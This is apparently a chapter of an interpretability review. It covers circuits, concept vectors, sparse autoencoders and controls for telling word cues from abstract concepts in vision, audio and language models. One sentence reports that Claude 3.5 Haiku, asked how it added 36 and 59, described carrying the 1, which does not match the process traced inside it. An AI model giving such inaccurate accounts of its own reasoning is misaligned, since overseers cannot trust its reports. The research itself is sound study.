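A circuit is a set of features and the connections among them. To find one, researchers look at the weights that a neuron applies to the features in earlier layers. In a convolutional network, the activation of a neuron at position p is

a(p) = max(0, b + Σ w_{i,d} · a_i(p + d))

where a_i is the activation of earlier feature i, d is a shift in position, w_{i,d} is the weight for that feature at that shift, and b is a constant. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a fairly late layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars. It looks for windows at the top of its part of the image and wheels at the bottom.

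This neuron detects cars by adding up simpler features, so a network can both combine features and have a car category. The neuron also depends on how the features are arranged, since wheels above windows would activate it less. In the cue-conflict test, a GoogLeNet classified images more often by texture than by shape, so a network of this design can apparently contain such detectors and still classify by texture when the two conflict.

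In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and no neuron there detects cars as cleanly. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixing can't be due to a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues think the mixing saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Another circuit shows how a network can become tolerant of a change in pose. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate, mirrored pathways for dog heads facing left and right, each of which inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to either pathway. These neurons are more abstract than the earlier ones by the invariance test, because they still respond when the head faces the other way. But the network detects the two cases separately, so the tolerance may not extend to a case it hasn't learned, such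 as a head seen from above. The Spider-Man neuron in CLIP could also work by combining separately detected cases.

The most thorough evidence in *Zoom In* is about curve detectors, which respond to a low-level feature. Olah and colleagues tested them with artificial curves, rotated the images that activated them, and set weights by hand to build detectors that behaved much like the originals. The weights of the car circuit show how InceptionV1 computes the car feature, but not how much its final labels depend on that feature. Editing the weights and checking whether the labels change would test this.

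### Finding a direction for a chosen concept

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed a way to test whether a class score depends on a concept that the researcher chooses, even if no single neuron represents it. They represent the concept as a direction in a layer's activations, called a concept activation vector. To find the vector for "striped", they record the layer's activations for pictures of striped things and for random pictures, then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

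The next step is to measure how the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for image x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for "zebra". The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

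The team applied this to GoogLeNet and a later version of Inception. The concept "striped" mattered for classifying zebras and "red" for classifying fire engines, although neither concept was a label in training. The concept "female" mattered for classifying aprons, which suggests a bias. The linear classifiers identified colours well in every layer but identified objects better in later layers, which agrees with the results of network dissection.

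The TCAV score measures how consistently a concept raises the class score, but not by how much. It would be 1 if stripes raised the zebra score slightly in every image, just as it would be if stripes determined the classification. A high TCAV score therefore doesn't show how much the classifier relies on the concept.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore refit the vector, typically 500 times, each time using different random pictures for comparison. They discard the concept unless its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test ruled out a "dotted" vector that had seemed important for zebras.

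They also tested the method on networks whose reliance on pictures or captions they could estimate independently. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with captions that were more reliable for some networks than for others. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated whether it had relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score rose too. These results support the method well, but the test was small and used two very different cues.

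*Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that vectors for the same concept in different layers are not equivalent and can give contradictory TCAV scores. A result from one layer could therefore be misleading, even if it passes the significance test.

### Directions for a cue that a network never learned

A concept vector can also seem important because the concept is correlated with the label in the test images. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ICON decomposition* with a VGG-16 trained to classify photographs of skin lesions. They added a microscope lens to some test photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, and to no other test photographs. This artefact did not appear in the training photographs, so the network could not have learned to associate it with melanoma.

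The usual methods still flagged the lens. A linear probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total across all concepts and classes as the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test images rose from 0.30 to 0.94. Two kinds of concept vector also gave the lens high scores. This is expected because every picture with the added lens shows melanoma, so a direction that separates these pictures from others will partly be a melanoma direction.

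Their alternative, ICON, divides the variance in a layer's activations among all the concepts and class labels at once, and gives any shared variance to the strongest contributor. It assigned the lens less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers of this network. The team also trained networks on photographs in which the lens did predict melanoma. As the lens became more common in the melanoma photographs, its share in the output layer rose from about zero to 43%.

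The early layers carried information about the lens whether or not the network had learned to use it. This information faded before the output in the network that hadn't, but remained prominent throughout a network that had.

ICON still measures variance, and Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature explaining about 5% of the variance could control a network's answers. A low ICON share in a hidden layer is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use a concept. This is less of a problem in the output layer, where the variance is in the class scores themselves.

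### Letting a program find the features

Concept vectors can only test concepts that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of feature activations f. The function σ sets most of these to zero, often by keeping only the largest. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature, and the decoder adds up the active features to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖², and some versions add a penalty for large feature activations.

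In the invented cat, car and bird layer, the dictionary could contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (1, 1) could then represent either a bird or a cat and a car together. Sparsity favours "bird" because that explanation needs only one feature. This would usually be right if cats, cars and birds were all rare, but it would be wrong for a picture of a cat in front of a car.

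*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found meaningful visual patterns in the sparse features of CLIP and DINOv2. It calls such features "candidate" features because they may change from one run to the next, split a concept into pieces or mix several concepts together.

Järve and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for different layers of a vision transformer at different points in its training. They matched features by how similarly the features ranked the same images. The layer in which a feature was easiest to detect changed mostly early in training, and more often to an earlier layer than to a later one. Their rule for deciding where a feature is present is lenient, because the threshold is half the similarity of the feature's best match elsewhere. If that similarity is only 0.1, anything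 above 0.05 counts. The method also doesn't test whether the transformer needs these features to classify images.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examines which features of a DINO vision transformer matter for different tasks. It reports that finding the outlines of objects relies on boundary features, and judging depth relies on three families of visual cues. Classification relies on "Elsewhere" detectors, which respond to the parts of an image outside an object when the object is present.

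An "Elsewhere" detector is hard to place on a scale from low-level to abstract. It responds to patches of background, but its response depends on an object in another part of the picture. Someone who looked only at the patches that activate it might label it "grass" or "sky", and network dissection would give it a very low score for the object because those patches don't overlap the object. Neither method would reveal that the detector carries information about the object.

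### From loudness to laughter

Researchers have found sparse features in audio networks that range from pitch and loudness to laughter and emotion. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) studied two speech transformers, Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper learned from labelled speech in many languages, and HuBERT learned by predicting hidden parts of English speech. For every layer, they used an autoencoder to express the activations as a sum of about 50 features from a dictionary of 6,144.

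Some features corresponded to laughter, sighs or sneezes, but the team found no single feature that reliably identified animal sounds or breathing. The team also used programs to caption the sounds that activated each feature, which produced descriptions such as "ringing alarms" and "high-pitched beeping". The first looks like a category of sound and the second like an acoustic property but, as with AST's neurons, captions alone aren't enough to confirm this.

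Other features matched phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. In the last layer, at least one feature labelled with the right phoneme was active in 92% of short slices of speech for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This test is lenient because dozens of features can be active at once and only one needed the right label.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. Aparin and colleagues report that over half of them reappear when they train a second autoencoder on the same activations, but their detailed figures for HuBERT support this only in the later layers. The proportion that reappeared was 7% in the first layer, 48% in the seventh, 70% in the tenth and 51% in the last. If low-level features are most common in early layers, a survey of sparse features may be least reliable there. HuBERT and Whisper shared few features, at most 180 of the 6,144 in any of the layers compared.

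Several experiments trained new classifiers on the activations to test whether the features carry information about accents, emotions and vowels. Because the classifiers were new, the results don't show that Whisper or HuBERT uses that information. The information was also spread across many features. Making the vowel "A" almost unrecognisable required removing 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary.

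Another experiment did change one of Whisper's own decisions, which is whether a recording contains speech. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings of noise or music. The team found the 100 features that best predicted this mistake and shifted them in the opposite direction. False detections fell from 37% to 11% on average, while the error rate for transcribing real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Whisper's decision therefore responds to these features and may depend on them. But the team chose the features for their predictive value and changed all 100 at once, so the result doesn't show whether they are low-level or abstract.

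*AR&D* (Faisal, Huy and colleagues, 2026) named features in Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio input. For each feature, a program captioned the four clips that best represented it, and a language model summarised the captions as a name. Experts rated 50 of these names at 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names the same procedure gave to the original neurons. As with MILAN, the raters judged the names by the clips that had produced them. The method also named only the 5,000 features whose clips were most alike, so the ratings don't describe the whole dictionary.

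The team then changed the values of features linked to an emotion or gender and checked the model's answers.

| Intended change in the answer | Changing sparse features | Changing original neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to happy | 75% | 13% |
| Sad to happy | 68% | 8% |
| Happy to angry | 47% | 4% |
| Female to male | 61% | 9% |

These features can affect a classification much more than single neurons can, but they may still represent acoustic properties. A "happy" feature could represent an energetic voice, and raising it would then make the model classify a neutral recording as happy. The model also may not normally rely on a feature, even if forcing that feature to a high value changes its answer. Large changes can badly disrupt a network. When Aparin and colleagues shifted Whisper's features three times as far, its transcription error rate rose to 98.4%.

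### Pitch, loudness and "piano"

In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) looked for low-level features in networks that compress audio so that other programs can generate or reconstruct it. Linear probes on the sparse features identified pitch, divided into 66 steps, with 75 to 87% accuracy. Accuracy was 17 to 63% for loudness and 17 to 46% for timbre (measured as brightness), each divided into 20 steps. Random guessing would give about 1.5% for pitch and 5% for the other two.

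Moving the features in the direction for a particular pitch, loudness or timbre changed that property of the sound and left the others mostly intact. The features therefore affect the networks' output, but the study did not test a sound classifier. Unlike a network that has to reconstruct a recording, a classifier can discard pitch and loudness if they don't help with the label. The probes also tested only for acoustic properties, so they could not have found a feature for "violin".

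A concept such as "piano" may not have a feature of its own. In *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) studied networks that place music and text descriptions in a shared space, so that a search for "melancholic piano" can find matching recordings. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on the 512-number lists that the networks use to represent music. For about 300 concepts, they compared the direction of the concept's name with the direction of every feature.

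A feature counted as a match if its similarity was more than four standard deviations above the average for that concept. If the similarities followed a bell curve, chance would produce only about 0.13 matches per concept (4,096 × 0.00003). Most concepts matched several features, so the large size of the dictionary is unlikely to explain the matches.

Name matching still poorly predicted which features the music activated. A simple classifier using only the features that matched a concept's name detected the concept in recordings little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. Guinot and colleagues then searched for a small group of features that could together reproduce the concept's direction while staying close to the activations of real music. With these groups, AUC rose to about 0.65–0.80.

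Strengthening or weakening the groups changed which recordings a search returned and the probability that a separate classifier gave to the concept's tag. The features therefore affected a classification, but the classifier was added for the test. Sparse autoencoders do not remove the problem of concepts being spread over several units. The useful unit for "piano" was a group of features, just as it was a group of neurons for "bird" in the invented layer.

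### Dictionary size and untrained networks

The experimenter chooses the dictionary's size, and this choice can change a survey's results. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for fur and one for dogs, so half of its features represent objects. A larger dictionary might keep the fur feature but split "dog" into ten breeds. Ten of its 11 features, or 91%, would represent objects, although the network is the same. Guinot and colleagues cite evidence of such splitting, and of the opposite problem, in which one feature absorbs several related factors.

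Faisal and colleagues compared dictionaries 4, 8 and 16 times as large as the layer. The score of the most coherent feature hardly changed, at 9.17, 9.31 and 9.33 (though the paper also reports the same three scores for three different layers). This is some evidence that larger dictionaries don't produce less coherent features. It doesn't show whether they split a broad feature into narrower ones, because ten features for ten breeds could each be perfectly coherent.

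Measuring the effect of changing features is better than counting them. If an experimenter removes every feature related to dogs, it should matter less whether the dictionary has one dog feature or ten. But the experimenter has to find all ten, and a missed one could compensate for those removed.

Features that look meaningful may not require a trained network. A network with random weights still preserves much of the information in its input, so similar pictures or sounds tend to produce similar activations. An autoencoder could learn those similarities, and a person could name them. Hermann and Lampinen found that probes could read colour, shape and texture from untrained networks. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues cite a finding that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to matter for an answer, can look much the same for a trained network and a randomised one.

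Faisal and colleagues compared their features with the original neurons and with randomly chosen clips. They did not run the obvious control, which is to train the same autoencoder on an untrained copy of the network and name the resulting features in the same way. The high ratings for their feature names could therefore partly reflect how easy it is to describe four similar sounds. Their steering results are harder to explain this way, because an untrained model would have no sensible answers about emotion to change.

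## Word cues and abstract features in language models

A language model is a network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and is trained to predict the next one. The low-level features of a text are those a program can check without knowing what any word means, such as whether "not" occurs, how long a sentence is, or how many words two sentences share. A network's response is abstract if it stays the same when the text is reworded or translated but changes when the same words are rearranged to mean something else.

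The distinction between low-level features and abstract concepts is less clear for text than for images. A neuron that responds only to "nobody" is responding to a particular string of letters, but that string is usually good evidence of a negative statement.

### Judging an inference from half of it

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers built two large collections of examples, SNLI and MultiNLI, by showing paid workers a sentence and asking them to write one new sentence of each kind.

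Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied SNLI and MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. They trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, compared with about 34% and 35% for always choosing the most common label.

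The workers' habits explain this. To write a contradiction, they often used a word like "nobody" or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" signaled contradiction in SNLI, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. To write a sentence that followed from the given one, workers replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". Sentences that neither contradicted the given one nor followed from it tended to be longer, because workers added details such as a purpose.

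Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into easy ones, which the simple classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full models, which were given both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the second sentence. The gap supports this, but a model that used only the simple classifier's cues would have got every hard example wrong, so the best model must also have been comparing the two sentences.

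### Who paid whom

A classifier can also compare two sentences without understanding either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) presents HANS, a test built around three rules of thumb that often give the right answer.

| Rule | What the rule assumes | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | A sentence implies any other sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
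| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A sentence implies any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

Few of MultiNLI's training examples contradicted these rules. The word-overlap rule gave the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, so given simplicity bias, we would expect networks to learn it.

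McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT was wrong every time the subject and object were swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Paid online workers scored 76% on HANS, with about the same accuracy on both kinds of example, so their mistakes probably didn't come from these rules.

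BERT probably had the information it needed. In earlier work cited by McCoy and colleagues, the same model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. This looks like another case of a network containing information that it doesn't use for a particular task.

Training data seems to be the main cause. When the team added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, most of the models did very well on the test. But models can also learn a new shortcut from the added data. In one experiment, the team left out the passive sentences from which the second sentence followed, but kept many from which it didn't. BERT then got 0% on the omitted kind, perhaps because it had learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

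The models that made these errors date from 2018 and 2019. Current language models are much larger and have learned from far more text, so it would be surprising if one confused who paid whom. However, a high score on HANS would no longer be strong evidence of understanding, because the test has been public for years and uses only 30 sentence templates, which a current model may have learned during training.

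*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the strongest signs of contradiction for a classifier that sees only the second sentences in SNLI. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that when language models write the examples, classifiers can still label them from the second sentence alone. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways.

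### A neuron for praise and blame

Tests like HANS examine only a model's answers. An early study of a language model's internal activations seemed to provide evidence for abstract features. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A simple classifier then used the network's activations to decide whether sentences were positive or negative. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier reached 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test on which the previous best was 90.2%. A single neuron contained almost all of the information about sentiment, although the network was trained without sentiment labels.

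Sentiment is abstract in that "a waste of money" and "I fell asleep halfway through" are both negative, though they have no words in common. But reviews are full of words like "great" and "awful", and a neuron that kept a running count of them would also track sentiment fairly well. The treebank is a better test than most because its creators designed it to evaluate how models handle combinations of words. Even so, a score of 91.8% could depend a good deal on counting such words.

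The network's advantage was also limited to text like its training data. It beat earlier methods on film and product reviews but had no noticeable advantage on a more general collection of opinions.

Later work looked for sentiment in directions rather than single neurons. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) removed a sentiment direction from every token in every layer, which lowered a model's accuracy by 38 points to 62%. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment, so the model must have stored something there about the words before it. This rules out a feature that responds only to the current word, but the model could still be keeping a running tally of positive and negative words.

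*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a similar experiment on three newer language models. Removing a direction for positive and negative feeling from a layer lowered the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on that layer by 5 to 37 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Because the accuracy is the classifier's and not the language model's, the result is better evidence of where the information is than of whether the language model uses it.

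### One BERT neuron on different collections of text

A neuron's apparent meaning can depend on which texts a researcher tries. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 neurons in BERT's final layer using four collections of sentences. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described someone taking an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, out of a pocket or bag.

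To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

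In BERT, random directions appeared just as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the network uses that neuron as a feature. Bau had found the opposite in AlexNet, where random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than single units did. BERT may organise its neurons differently, but Bau also used a different method, which scored units against a fixed list of concepts.

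Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, so they form clusters. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to come from one cluster, and a person will see that they have something in common. Each dataset occupies its own region of the layer, so another dataset will have a different cluster at the extreme. Annotators also differed considerably in how readily they saw patterns.

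Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The team divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of word–neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, though chance would give almost none. The words involved most often included "can", "is", "are" and "was", along with the quotation mark. The test counted only words, so it couldn't have detected a feature for an idea that people express in many ways. Still, only these neurons' connection to very common words clearly held across collections.

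### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues removed features from a classifier that labeled people as professors or nurses based on short biographies. They chose training examples in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

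The classifier took a language model's activations as input, and the team used a sparse autoencoder to describe those activations as features. They found the features that most affected the classifier's answers and read the texts that activated each one. For example, they kept a feature that responded to nursing words such as "RN" but removed one that responded to female-related words.

Before the removal, the classifier identified the correct profession for about 62% of the balanced test set, and its answers matched the person's gender about 87% of the time. Afterwards, it identified the correct profession 88.5% of the time and matched gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected if gender had no effect. Its accuracy was then 76.0% on the group it handled worst. According to the project page for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the method can do as well as training on balanced data. *Decoding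 Dark Matter* (2024) raised profession accuracy by another 1.7 points using autoencoders specialised for rare concepts.

This is strong evidence that the classifier had relied on the features the team removed, but not that those features represented gender as a category. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that the task is too simple. The method could have succeeded by removing only features that respond to particular words, since biographies usually contain many words like "she" and "his". *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) obtained comparable accuracy with a faster method on three language models, but it used the same collection of biographies, so the objection applies there too.

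Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether a model can lose a stereotype and still recognise the group concerned. They removed sparse features from the language model Gemma-2-9B, choosing them for their effect on the output. This reduced stereotypes linking professions to race and gender, but the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. The stereotypes therefore seem to depend partly on features that name recognition doesn't need. For stereotypes about education, removing features chosen by correlation worked better, so how researchers select features can affect what removing them appears to show.

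### Arithmetic from many simple rules

Arithmetic has exact methods that work for any numbers, so it's a good test of whether a network uses a general procedure or a collection of cues. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They report the most detail on Llama3-8B.

They first looked for the parts of the model that mattered, using activation patching as Huang and Chang had. They copied one component's activations from a problem such as "21 + 17 =" into a run on "226 − 68 =" and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. To check the resulting circuit c, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages and calculated

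F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

Here NL is the model's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any answer. M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced by averages. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as M and 0 if it does no better than ∅. F averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to answer correctly.

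Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers from 140 to 160. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three, so the model answers 158 even though no single neuron computes the subtraction.

A program matched a neuron to a rule if the overlap between the problems that most activated the neuron and the problems that fitted the rule was above 0.6. It found at least one matching rule for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

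Nikankin and colleagues then tested the rules by removing neurons. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. They also tested individual problems, where removing neurons for several of the rules that applied lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. The comparison neurons were also important for arithmetic, which makes this a better control than choosing neurons from the whole network.

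The explanation is incomplete. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, although those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less in total. People also chose the list of possible rules. Llama3-8B receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't work through the digits as people do on paper. A model that received separate digits might learn a different method.

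The model gets its answers by adding up cues that aren't low-level. Nothing in the single token for "226" marks it as even or as close to 200, so the model had to learn both. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 responds to 226 − 68 and would also have to respond to 300 − 140, although the two subtractions share no numbers. In this respect the model resembles the scene classifier that recognised ski resorts from snow, mountains and houses.

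Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mixture in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million sparse features, then traced how the features affected one another. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the answer as near 92 and another computed its last digit, 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, which doesn't match this process.

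One of the features represents a simple rule, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but the model also applies it in very different texts with no plus sign. For example, the feature was active in a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume would have appeared in about 1960, where the model had to predict the year 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

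### "Small" in three languages

Translation can change every word of a text while keeping nearly the same meaning, so it separates words from concepts more sharply than most tests do. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found groups of features for smallness, opposites and largeness active in all three languages, along with separate features that tracked the language of the prompt.

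To check that the model used these features, they changed one group at a time.

| Features replaced | Replacement | Result in each language |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt | A word meaning "small" |
| Smallness | Features for heat, taken from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" |
| Language of the prompt | Features for another language | The same answer in the new language |

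In the first two replacements, features from an English prompt produced correct French and Chinese words, so later parts of the model must use these features in much the same way whatever the language. A feature might still combine separate cues for "small", "petit" and the Chinese word, as the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP may combine separate cues for costumes, drawings and letters. Even then, the rest of the model would be using the feature as a single concept.

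The evidence has limits. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language. Replacing opposites with synonyms worked only when the team raised the synonym features to several times their normal activation. The method also doesn't trace how the model directs its attention between words, which seems to be how the features for opposites lead to "large". Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Their results show that a language model can use features shared across languages, but not that it usually does.

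A broader measurement suggests that such features are common. The team translated paragraphs on many subjects and measured what share of the features active in either version were active in both. This overlap was highest in the middle layers and lower at the beginning and end. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between English and Chinese. Anthropic describes this as "a degree of conceptual universality". However, the shared features were more directly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

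Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on different mixtures of languages and analyzed them using the same kind of features. They also found very similar features across languages, and language-specific ones in the later layers. The pattern was the same in models trained without any English.

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also use features for a concept that the prompt doesn't name. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active, and the model answered "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model also linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so a concept and a word association can contribute to the same answer.

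### Features for reasoning, or for "let's break this down"

Researchers have also used sparse features to look for reasoning, a less definite concept than "small". The usual method compares step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and selects the features that are much more active on the solutions. But these solutions also contain words and phrases typical of such writing, such as "wait" and "I need to figure out".

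Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such phrases alone could activate these features. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning text, they took up to 100 features with the largest difference in activation. They found the words that most activated each feature, then inserted a few of them into ordinary web text, for example three tokens into a 64-token passage. If a feature tracked reasoning, the inserted words should have changed its activation very little.

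They measured the effect with Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation with inserted words − mean activation without) / standard deviation

In the main experiments, 45 to 90% of the features responded to the inserted words. The paper gives the same range for all 22 combinations it tested, but its tables for additional models and feature selection methods show a range of 43 to 96%.

The test for a response was lenient because it required an effect size (d) of only 0.2, which is small, and the team kept the result from the most effective of eight ways of inserting words. With a threshold of 0.8, the share of features that responded was 23 to 66% in the main experiments but no more than 8% in two older Gemma-2 models. Inserted words clearly activate many supposed reasoning features, but the strength of the effect varies widely between models.

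Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to hypothesize what each feature detected and write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning passages that should not. Gemini found counterexamples for the features and classified none of them as genuine reasoning features.

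Some of these counterexamples are convincing. One feature responded to a first-person account of a subtraction problem about stickers but not to an impersonal paraphrase of the same subtraction. Others depend on what counts as reasoning. One text "without reasoning" contained a plan for ironing a shirt step by step, which many people would call simple reasoning. One "reasoning" passage was someone's account of thinking about recent progress in AI, and its paraphrase stated facts about that progress but left out most of the thinking. Running the same procedure on a feature known to be abstract would also be a useful check, because a language model that can keep revising its examples might find exceptions to almost any feature.

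The fault may lie with the autoencoder rather than the language model. Ma and colleagues show mathematically that a sparse autoencoder tends to keep a single steady cue and discard information spread over many directions. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue of size 1 in one direction, and its other distinguishing information has the same total size but is spread randomly over 100 directions, about 0.1 in each. In their simplified version, the sparsity penalty shrinks the value in every direction by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue survives at 0.8, but only about 1% of the squared size of the other information remains. The language model might therefore represent reasoning in a form that no single sparse feature captures, and Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule this out.

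These results are compatible with the work on "small", since a language model could easily have a shared feature for smallness but no single feature for reasoning. The studies also used different methods. Lindsey and colleagues studied the meaning of a particular word and traced the features that affected the model's answer, while Ma and colleagues studied a broad kind of behaviour and chose features by how their activations differed between two kinds of text.

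### Rewording, translation and inserted words

The controls in these studies work by changing the words and the meaning separately.

| Control | Words | Meaning | If a feature tracks words | If a feature tracks meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging, as in HANS | Mostly the same | Changes | Response stays | Response changes |
| Inserting trigger words | A few added | Target meaning still absent | Response appears | No response |
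| Rewording | Many change | Stays | Response disappears | Response stays |
| Translation | Nearly all change | Stays | Response disappears | Response stays |

Inserting word cues into unrelated text can reveal that a feature responds when it shouldn't, while rewording can reveal that it fails to respond when it should. Translation is an extreme form of rewording, so a feature that passes it may still respond too widely. For example, a feature for opposites that works in English, French and Chinese might also respond to "the opposite side of the street". Inserting phrases like that into unrelated text would test for this.

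A rewording test is reliable only if the paraphrase keeps the property being tested, as the passage about AI progress illustrates. A person should check this for each paraphrase, and ideally the model should still give the same answer. If the answer changes along with the feature's activation, the new wording may have disrupted the whole model rather than one feature.

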